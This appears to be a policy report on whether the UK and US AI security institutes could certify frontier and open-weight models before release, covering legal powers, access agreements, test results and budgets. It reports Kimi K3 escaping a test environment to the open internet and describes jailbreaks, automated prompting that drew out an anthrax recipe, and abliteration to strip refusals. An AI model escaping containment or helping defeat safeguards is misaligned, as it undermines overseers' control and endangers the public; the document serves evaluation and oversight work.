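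Reynolds's worry is partly justified, because the leading developers are American and Chinese, and a company can leave a medium-sized foreign market more easily than its own country. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. However, the UK had no law on frontier AI, and the rate in the EU, which has one, was only four percentage points higher. These figures don't isolate the effect of a testing law, but they give little reason to expect a mass departure. The objection is also weaker for open-weight models, since Britons could still download the weights from abroad. For the same reason, a purely British ban would do little to keep a dangerous open-weight model away from attackers.

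In early December 2026, nearly two years after the government's promise, UK AISI still had no statute and no power over releases. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Even people who want a British AI law disagree about whether the institute should enforce it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making the institute an independent technical body and argues that becoming a regulator would threaten trust in it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reports that a research group has called for a dedicated regulator that could compel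 access for testing and set conditions for public release. Such a regulator could make the institute's findings binding, so the institute would not have to block releases itself.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

CAISI also owes its present form to an announcement, by the Commerce Secretary, and it belongs to NIST, which is not a regulator. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI that might have given the center a bigger part. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary procedure in section 3:

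1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified way to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. They consult NIST and several White House officials.
2. The NSA director determines when a model's capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others at the Department of War. NIST is not on this second list.
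3. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model it is building is covered.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The classified threshold determines which models the government may examine early, but none of these steps sets a standard that a model must meet before release. A developer could hand over a covered model, learn during the early examination that it can write devastating attack software, and still release it without breaching the order.

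The 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, such as companies that operate critical infrastructure, and the public release would normally come later. This suits a developer that opens a hosted model to a few customers at a time. Open-weight releases have no natural equivalent of that limited first stage, because anyone can download the weights once they are public. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model with extensive knowledge of virology but little hacking ability would fall outside it.

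Section 3(c) then rules out reading any of this as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and explicitly includes requirements for publishing models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, notes that under a voluntary design, major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, or the review may be too short to find the risks.

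### How the government restricted releases anyway

Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

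The disclaimer in the order was no obstacle, because it applies only to section 3. Another clause preserves any authority that Congress has given to a department, and Congress has given the Commerce Department broad authority over exports. The department can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States. A company that serves customers worldwide and employs people from many countries might be unable to obey a strict control without switching its model off. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court.

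CAISI and the export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, both belong to the Commerce Department, but there is no clear public evidence that the bureau acted on a CAISI finding. The Congressional Research Service describes the suspension as concerning a model with advanced cyber capabilities and doesn't mention a CAISI finding. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI formally made the decision under government pressure. A CAISI test could have prompted the government's request, but officials can make a request without one. Neither case establishes that an adverse CAISI finding leads to a restriction, as a certifier's refusal would.

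Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, and there is a good case for the label. The government made one developer withdraw its best models and persuaded another to hold back part of a launch. Any developer that gets a request in future will remember that the Commerce Department can follow it with an order. If companies then wait to launch until officials are comfortable, they are asking for permission, whatever the executive order calls it. It is also a poor form of licensing because outsiders cannot look up the requirements. The administration had not published its framework by mid-October.

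Officials could reply that this was an emergency. The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, so in June the government had no agreed procedure for a model with unusual cyber capabilities. Congress wrote export-control law for sensitive technology, and the models were available again in under three weeks. On this view, a brief emergency restriction does not create a licensing system, and the test is whether the government keeps imposing such restrictions once the framework exists.

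Both readings can be partly right. The government acted as a gatekeeper, a body whose refusal stops or delays a release, although no general rule required developers to obtain a licence. CAISI was not the gatekeeper under either reading. The emergency defence is stronger for the Anthropic order than it would be for a regular practice of making requests, which would not depend on an emergency and would leave little for a court to review.

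Anthropic's models were hosted, so the company could withdraw them and later bring them back. Export controls are poorly suited to open weights because the export regulations generally exclude software and technology published without restriction. The Biden administration's short-lived January 2025 rule on model weights also exempted published weights. An official who wanted to stop an open-weight release would have to act before publication and explain why the exclusion didn't apply.

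### Bills that would require vetting

Congress could give testing legal force by statute. The most direct proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and they could not deploy a system without complying. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The senators chose the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, over the Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI.

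The Congressional Research Service's explainer covers two other proposals. The AI Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, would require evaluations before deployment, but it mainly addresses discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs and housing. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set up transparency and assessment frameworks, and security testing, for frontier models. According to the explainer, Congress could either keep the voluntary approach or require tests of certain models before release.

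Outside pressure for compulsory tests has grown. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. But a law could require a developer to undergo an audit and publish the result, and still let it release a model that did badly. To give a certificate legal force, the drafters would also have to specify who judges the audit and what happens if a model fails.

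The prospects for a law granting this power are poor while the president opposes regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for heavy regulation among members of the new Congress but notes that a bill would have to survive a veto. Overriding one takes two-thirds of both chambers. Some Republicans are interested. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of the 26 founding members of a House group on AI safety are Republicans. But the group wants "targeted" measures that don't endanger innovation, and seven Republicans are too few to override a veto.

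### Constitutional limits on licensing published weights

If Congress passed a law requiring a certificate before anyone could publish the weights of a powerful model, a developer would probably challenge it under the First Amendment as a prior restraint, which is a rule that prevents speech instead of penalising it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government required a licence to export encryption software and counted posting it online as an export. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed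 that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the government has more room to regulate code because of what it does when a computer runs it.

Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code, because programmers write code partly for other programmers to read, while nobody reads several hundred billion numbers for what they express. A government lawyer would argue that publishing weights is like handing out a machine. The developer would answer that researchers study weights and build on them, and that scientists share results by publishing them. The government's argument is probably stronger for a model that can break into computers than for one that provides dangerous information about virology, because courts are most suspicious of laws that restrict speech for its content.

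Danger alone may not justify restricting a publication if similar material is available elsewhere. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after others published similar material. A licensing law that bound American developers could fail for a similar reason if a Chinese model of nearly equal ability were free to download, because the government would struggle to explain what the restriction achieved.

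A narrow law would have a better chance of surviving in court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censorship board to decide quickly, to go to court promptly if it refused a film, and to bear the burden of proof in court. A certifier of models would likewise need to meet a deadline and show a judge why a score of, say, 40% on a virology test was too high. It would struggle to rely on a classified threshold that the developer had never seen.

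A separate objection applies if the executive acts without Congress. Under the major-questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic and political importance. A general licensing system for AI built from export-control law would be vulnerable to this objection. A three-week restriction on two models is much less vulnerable, particularly since export-control law explicitly concerns national security. A clear statute would resolve this objection, but the free-speech objection would remain.

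### Powers in China and the European Union

China already has something like a release check for hosted services. Article 17 of its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if their services could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee set pass marks for the assessment in TC260-003. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate sample of questions that it ought to refuse.

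Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has a requirement that definite. But much of the Chinese test concerns political and social content, and the pass marks apply to the model's ordinary answers, not to its answers after someone has fine-tuned it to stop refusing. The interim measures also exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore need official clearance for a hosted chatbot at home, but the measures barely address what people abroad do with the model's weights.

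The European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and represents the EU in the institutes' international network, supervises models after release rather than approving them beforehand. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above $10^{25}$ training operations. Developers of open-weight models above the threshold must also assess and reduce those risks.

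Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer reduce the risk. The Commission can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026.

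The AI Office is the clearest exception to the rule that institutes can't compel anyone. Its powers would still be less effective for open weights than for a hosted service, because a recall would not reach copies already downloaded. Once the weights were published, the AI Office could also download them without demanding access, though it might still need the developer's help to find out how the safeguards work.

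## Access to models that depends on developers' consent

Unlike the AI Office, UK AISI and CAISI cannot demand access to models, so before a release they can test only what the developer chooses to give them. Developers have sometimes provided the interface a paying customer uses and sometimes a version with its guardrails removed. Most kinds of access don't allow the institutes to test tamper resistance.

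### What each kind of access lets a tester find out

A developer can grant any of the following, separately or in combination.

| Access | What the tester can do | Use in judging tamper resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Send text to the model and read the answers | Can expose weak refusals, but the weights never change |
| A version with reduced safeguards | Query the model without its filters, or with weaker refusals | Indicates what an attacker would gain by removing the safeguards |
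| Permission to fine-tune | Train the model further on the developer's computers, by methods the developer allows | Covers some attacks, often with the developer watching |
| The weights | Run, train and edit a private copy | Covers any attack open to someone who downloads the model |
| Internal documents | Read how the developer trained the model and built its safeguards | Helps the tester to choose attacks |

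Ordinary queries can be enough to disprove a developer's claim. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI staff asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. After a failure like that, there is no need to test whether the model's refusals survive fine-tuning. But if the chatbot had kept refusing, the staff would still have learned nothing about the effects of fine-tuning, which changes the weights, because two models can answer every query identically and still respond very differently to that change.

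A toy model with only two weights, $u$ and $v$, makes this concrete. Given a number $x$, it returns $uvx$. Let the harmful skill be returning $x$ itself, so that an attacker wants $uv = 1$. Model A has $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, while Model B has both weights at 0. Both models return zero whatever the question, so no number of queries could tell them apart. Now fine-tune each on a single example, $x = 1$ with the desired answer 1, taking $\tfrac{1}{2}(uv-1)^2$ as the error. Each step changes the weights to

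$$u + \eta\, v\,(1-uv), \qquad v + \eta\, u\,(1-uv).$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, Model A learns the skill in three steps, as its answer rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.84, then 0.99. Model B never changes, because both of its updates are multiplied by zero.

So Model B looks perfectly tamper-resistant to anyone who can only fine-tune it. Somebody who holds the model can set both weights to 0.1 and fine-tune again, and it then learns the skill in eight steps. They could also skip the training and set both weights to 1. Real models have billions of weights and nobody knows what values to enter, but attackers do edit weights directly. In one common method, abliteration, they find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and alter the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own website would not normally let a customer edit the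 weights this way.

Testing a version with reduced safeguards gives an idea of how much harm a successful attacker could do, but it doesn't show how hard the attack would be, which is what a claim of tamper resistance is about. If that version has very little knowledge of virology, the difficulty hardly matters. Otherwise the tester still needs to attack the real safeguards, and there is no good substitute for having the weights to do that. Having the weights also lets an institute try secret methods on its own machines without the developer seeing them.

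Documents describing how a model was trained help testers evaluate it. A developer that has filtered virology out of its training data, for example, can tell the tester what it removed, and the tester can then try putting it back. Without this information, the tester has to guess what was removed. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in May 2024 that access usually meant prompting a model through a programming interface, with no view of the training data. Two years later, The New York Times reported that UK AISI's researchers still received no information about how the top models were trained.

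The Ada Lovelace Institute also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which the model an institute tests differs from the one the public gets. An institute can easily address this for open-weight models by printing on the certificate a cryptographic hash of the file it tested, a short code that changes if even one weight changes. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that they have the same file. Users of a hosted service can't do this check, so open-weight models are easier to certify in this respect, one of the few in which they are. For this to work, the institute must have the final weights before release.

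### What developers have agreed to

The first arrangement dates from the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, the companies that accepted it included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Government agencies were to test these companies' next models before and after deployment. UK AISI's early requests for access relied on commitments from this period.

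The American institute made its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company, under which the institute would receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

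On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers with which it has testing agreements. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, the new agreements cover tests before deployment, further assessment afterwards and joint research, with the option of testing in classified settings. NIST said that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and that developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards. The government had renegotiated its older partnerships to fit the administration's AI policy.

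NIST's announcements leave out most of what a certifier would want to know. They set no minimum testing period, don't define a "major" model, and don't mention weights or permission to fine-tune. They also don't explain what happens if a developer ignores a bad result. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) noted the same omission in the first two agreements, whose full texts were not public. The missing definition matters because a developer has some freedom to decide that a model doesn't count. OpenAI, for example, published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model" (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust over delayed Gemini*, 2025).

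According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, the agreements are not contracts, and companies can apparently withdraw at any time. Without the full texts, outsiders can't check whether a company has to give notice first.

The government took down the May announcement within a week. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the page showed an error message on 11 May. The link later redirected to CAISI's home page. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately reply to questions. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that officials told CAISI's staff to remove the page without telling them why. It describes a struggle at the time between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and aides opposed to regulation. In a letter on 13 August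 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the removal and explain why CAISI could no longer publish some of its assessments.

The deletion probably did not end the testing. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* says the programme may have continued unchanged, and CAISI was still evaluating models that summer. NIST had also emailed the opening of the announcement to its subscribers, so the government could hardly have been trying to keep the agreements secret. But in mid-May, a developer or foreign buyer could not look up even the official summary of the terms.

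Britain's arrangements are no easier to inspect. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, which is voluntary and not legally binding, says the two sides may expand OpenAI's partnership with UK AISI, including through a new programme for sharing technical information. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it has access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities. A certifier would have to disclose this, because the public would need to know which models it had examined.

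In the best cases, developers have voluntarily given institutes much more than the ability to query a model. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with UK AISI on safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. CyberScoop reported that the company supplied prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitoring models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes access at various stages of a model's development. An institute that had this kind of access to every model would know a lot about hosted safeguards. But neither company's account describes a standing right to the weights, and many of the safeguards this work improved were monitors and filters, which anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove.

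### Late and missing access

By May 2024, months after the Bletchley arrangement, three of the four major developers had released their latest models without first giving UK AISI the access it had asked for, according to reporting cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had said in April that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. According to Haven, however, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through by June, while OpenAI had shared models after launch and it was uncertain whether it had shared any before.

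Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and later told TIME that it had given UK AISI the model only after that date. It published a short account of the model 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added 17 pages on its evaluations, which mentioned outside testers without naming them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was honouring them and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by UK AISI.

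Part of the dispute was over what counts as a release. In April a Google executive had called the model "experimental", although the company had already offered it to all its free users. The parliamentarians wanted Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, according to Fortune. Google's distinction has some merit for a hosted model, which a company can try out, fix and withdraw if necessary, but none for open weights, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

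UK AISI's access to Anthropic's Mythos models changed within a year. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive the first of them for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement, The New York Times reported. Later that year Anthropic withheld a successor, Mythos 5.1, from the institute's pre-release tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Only selected American organisations could use that model at the time, so the decision may reflect limits on foreign access more than any falling-out with the institute. Without pre-release access, a certifier could not have certified the model before launch. UK AISI could still test it later, but eWeek points out that the institute would miss the period when Anthropic could change the safeguards before release.

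The companies in these cases had all agreed to cooperate, but most of the leading open-weight developers have no known agreement with CAISI. In May 2026, The Next Web counted five companies with such agreements: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some of them also publish open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, but they offer their strongest models only as hosted services. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai were not on the list. Meta, France's Mistral AI and Amazon were also absent, though at Bletchley all three had accepted the principle of government testing, Amazon through its cloud business.

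Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an institute can download them and test the model without the developer's agreement. It can attack the model as much as it likes, with better access than it usually gets to a hosted model. But a certificate issued at that point comes too late to affect the decision to publish.

### Kimi K3, tested a few days before its weights came out

Kimi K3 is an unusual case because Moonshot released it in two stages. The company launched it as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, when the public could already use the model but Moonshot had not yet released the weights. Moonshot then released them under a custom licence, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. NIST does not mention any special access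 from Moonshot.

The institutes ran two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far it gets towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

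The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. NIST concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small and weakly defended business networks by itself once it has initial access. The simulation was easier to attack than most real networks because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

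Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. That arguably made the open-weight model easier to test, because the testers could measure its cyber ability without first removing any refusals.

The samples were rather small for a certifier's purposes. One success in ten attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. No successes on 41 vulnerabilities gives an upper bound of about 7%, if the vulnerabilities are treated as a random sample of similar ones. The institutes presented the results as preliminary. They said they had run only a "selective set" of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and had based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

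They reported no tests of biology or chemistry and no fine-tuning. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a plan to put Kimi K3 through the fuller set of cyber tests, already used for other open-weight models, once its weights were public. The plan was sensible for tracking the gap between open and closed models, and it gave defenders some warning. A certifier would have needed Moonshot to hand over the weights in early July and wait for an answer before releasing them.

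New evidence arrived after publication. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats. An institute that had certified the model in July would have had to decide whether this justified withdrawing the certificate.

### GLM-5.2, tested with the weights in hand

CAISI had much better access to GLM-5.2. Z.ai published the weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores. It had done a similar evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025.

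GLM-5.2's cyber ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model that Anthropic had released in February. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI wrote, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working attack but don't mention a criminal purpose. Someone could apparently get its help with an attack by not stating a malicious purpose.

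It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how detailed the answer was, but not whether it was correct, so a confident recipe that would never work counts against a model as much as a real one. The accuracy of the answers is surely what matters most for a certificate about biological weapons.

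CAISI had the access it needed to test GLM-5.2's tamper resistance, but it did not fine-tune the model to remove its refusals or test a version from which anyone else had removed them. In its report, CAISI warns that abliteration and similar methods can strip refusals from open-weight models, and it calls its results a "lower bound" on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

That choice can reasonably be defended. Trained refusals have done so badly in independent tests that another demonstration might have added little, and CAISI was mainly comparing Chinese models with American ones. Z.ai had published no safeguard results, so CAISI had no claim of tamper resistance to check. The omission would be harder to defend in a certificate, which would have to state how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards, even if a few dollars would be enough.

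The two assessments also score GLM-5.2 differently enough to change whether it would meet some pass marks. CAISI's July report gives it 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points, while the joint assessment of Kimi K3, two weeks later, gives it 24%. Different test settings may well explain the gap, which doesn't change the conclusion that GLM-5.2 trails the best hosted models. But if a certifier had set the maximum score at 23%, the model would have passed under the July report and failed under the joint assessment.

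## Staff, budgets and computing power

CAISI or UK AISI could find out why GLM-5.2 got two different scores on ExploitBench by rerunning the test under both sets of conditions. That would take engineers and rented chips, and the two institutes have very different budgets for them.

### What each institute has

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes more about its resources. Its website lists funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for research grants. In a January 2026 progress update, the UK government said the institute had tested 30 frontier models and had received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review. The update doesn't divide that sum by year, but at £66 million a year it would last a little over three and a half years.

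UK AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in national programmes. Other researchers use the same machines, so this figure isn't comparable with a budget. The UK government reports that the country's AI computing capacity rose from 2 exaflops (billion billion calculations per second) in 2024 to 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030. These figures don't measure how much computing the institute uses.

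People quote both $10 million and $15 million as CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million, which members of the House describe in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) as part of $55 million for NIST's research and measurement work on AI. The $15 million figure comes from a May 2026 cost estimate by Weinbaum and Tellis for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. IFP adds to the appropriation half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, because the loan covered two fiscal years. The loan was mainly for evaluating models and testing safeguards, which is only part of CAISI's mandate but is the work a certifier needs most.

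By that account, the loan period ended in September, so CAISI may now have less to spend than it had when Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026) called $15 million too little to assess models systematically. The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, but Congress has not yet decided. The House plan would cut NIST as a whole by $160 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). The Senate's version, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

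There seems to be no official public figure for CAISI's staff or computing, but IFP's cost model allows a rough guess. It charges about $350,000 a year for each employee, adds 10% for other overheads, and then adds 10% of the result for contractors and 8% for computing. A center with $N$ employees therefore costs

$$N \times 350{,}000 \times 1.10 \times 1.18 \approx 454{,}000\,N \text{ dollars a year.}$$

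At those rates, $15 million pays for 33 people and about $1 million of computing, and $10 million pays for 22 people. CAISI could have more staff if other parts of government lend it some.

### Who does the auditing in nine other industries

Whether 33 people is too few depends on the job. Stein and colleagues tried to estimate what the job would require by studying how governments audit other risky industries. They began with sectors classed as critical infrastructure in the United States, the EU and Britain, kept those with especially fast innovation (judged by patents), and picked a typical product or security system in each. Eight of their cases are American: civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. They added the EU's oversight of large online platforms because such audits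 are less common in the United States.

Stein and colleagues rated each industry from 1 to 3 on several factors, as the full version of their study, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), explains. They used Britain's National Risk Register to rate the scale of possible harm. To rate uncertainty about the risks, they looked at the length of the technical standards and how many were unfinished. They used salaries to estimate the scarcity of skills and Google News results to estimate public attention. The other factors were the cost of checking a company's claims, the sensitivity of the information, and how far a few firms dominate the market.

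Nuclear cybersecurity had the highest average, 2.66, followed by aviation at 2.43. Accounting and radio devices had the lowest, 1.43. Public bodies generally did more of the auditing in the industries with high scores, and private auditors did most of it in those with low ones. The researchers turn this pattern into a procedure:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If the risks are large or poorly understood, the claims expensive to check, or the information sensitive, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints.
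2. Consider efficiency. A large volume of audits favours private firms, provided they don't need sensitive information. Rare skills favour whoever has them or can acquire them quickly.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, a range that starts slightly above accounting's score and ends above nuclear cybersecurity's. A government therefore can't use the case studies to determine how dangerous AI is, and a reader who thinks the risks are modest could follow the same procedure and choose private auditors. But the researchers think public bodies should run model tests themselves when the tests concern critical risks such as national security, need deep access to the model and involve sensitive information. Attacking an open-weight model's safeguards to measure its underlying virology capability fits that description well.

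The study describes what governments do but doesn't measure whether it works, and it acknowledges that its rating cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Nine cases is also a small sample, especially since three of them concern cybersecurity.

### How many people a public body would need

To estimate staffing, Stein and colleagues divided the number of public employees who work on audits in each industry by that industry's revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024. The table gives the results for the three industries where they judged audits most critical and the market most concentrated. The last column applies IFP's rates to Stein and colleagues' staffing figures, so its numbers appear in neither source.

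| Industry | Public auditing staff | Scaled to $25 billion of revenue | Technical share of staff | Yearly cost at IFP's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% | $45–91 million |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% | $273–409 million |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% | $568–909 million |

The researchers conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if the risks of AI prove critical. The nuclear row is the least reliable, because it scales up from about 40 people overseeing a market worth well under $1 billion to a market worth $25 billion. The AI industry's revenue has also grown since 2024, which would raise the estimate in every row. But as the researchers acknowledge, revenue is a poor guide to the workload. It is especially poor for open-weight models, because a developer that gives its weights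 away may earn very little from a model that needs as much testing as any other.

UK AISI's technical staff would reach the bottom of the medical-device range if all of them audited models, but some work on alignment, societal resilience and many other subjects. CAISI's estimated 33 people are about a third of that minimum.

The study also recommends a mix of computer engineers, compliance specialists, and experts in fields such as cybersecurity. UK AISI does well here, with staff who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Both institutes have weaker access to information than their counterparts in the three industries in the table, where the public body can demand it at any time.

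### Twenty certificates a year

If CAISI dropped all its other work and spent a $15 million budget on 20 certificates a year, it could spend $750,000 on each. The number of certificates and the dropping of other work are both assumptions, and the second is very generous to the certifier.

In the first half of 2024, Stein and colleagues asked 11 experts from developers, regulators, universities and non-profits how much labour it takes to audit one model. For a critical audit one to three years later, the experts expected specialists to spend 10 to 100 person-months trying to draw dangerous knowledge out of the model. Tests with special tools and deeper access would take another 10 to 100 person-months, judging the results 3 to 20, and managing the project 2 to 5. The total is 25 to 225 person-months, which would cost $0.73 million to $6.6 million at $350,000 a year per person.

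So $750,000 just covers the lowest estimate, with about $20,000 left for computing. Adding all the low ends together and all the high ends together exaggerates the spread, and AI agents can now do some of the work that the experts expected people to do. Even so, a certifier would not want to budget for the lowest estimate every time.

IFP's proportions would leave more for computing, about $51,000 per certificate. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that each fine-tuning run costs $50, so this would pay for roughly 1,000 attacks. If all of them failed, the worst-case chance that at least one of 1,000 outside attempts succeeds would be about 95%. Spending the entire $750,000 on 15,000 runs would lower that chance to 18% if they all failed, but would leave no money for people to design the runs or read the results. The $50 estimate is also for a model of 6.9 billion parameters, and the leading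 open-weight models are many times larger.

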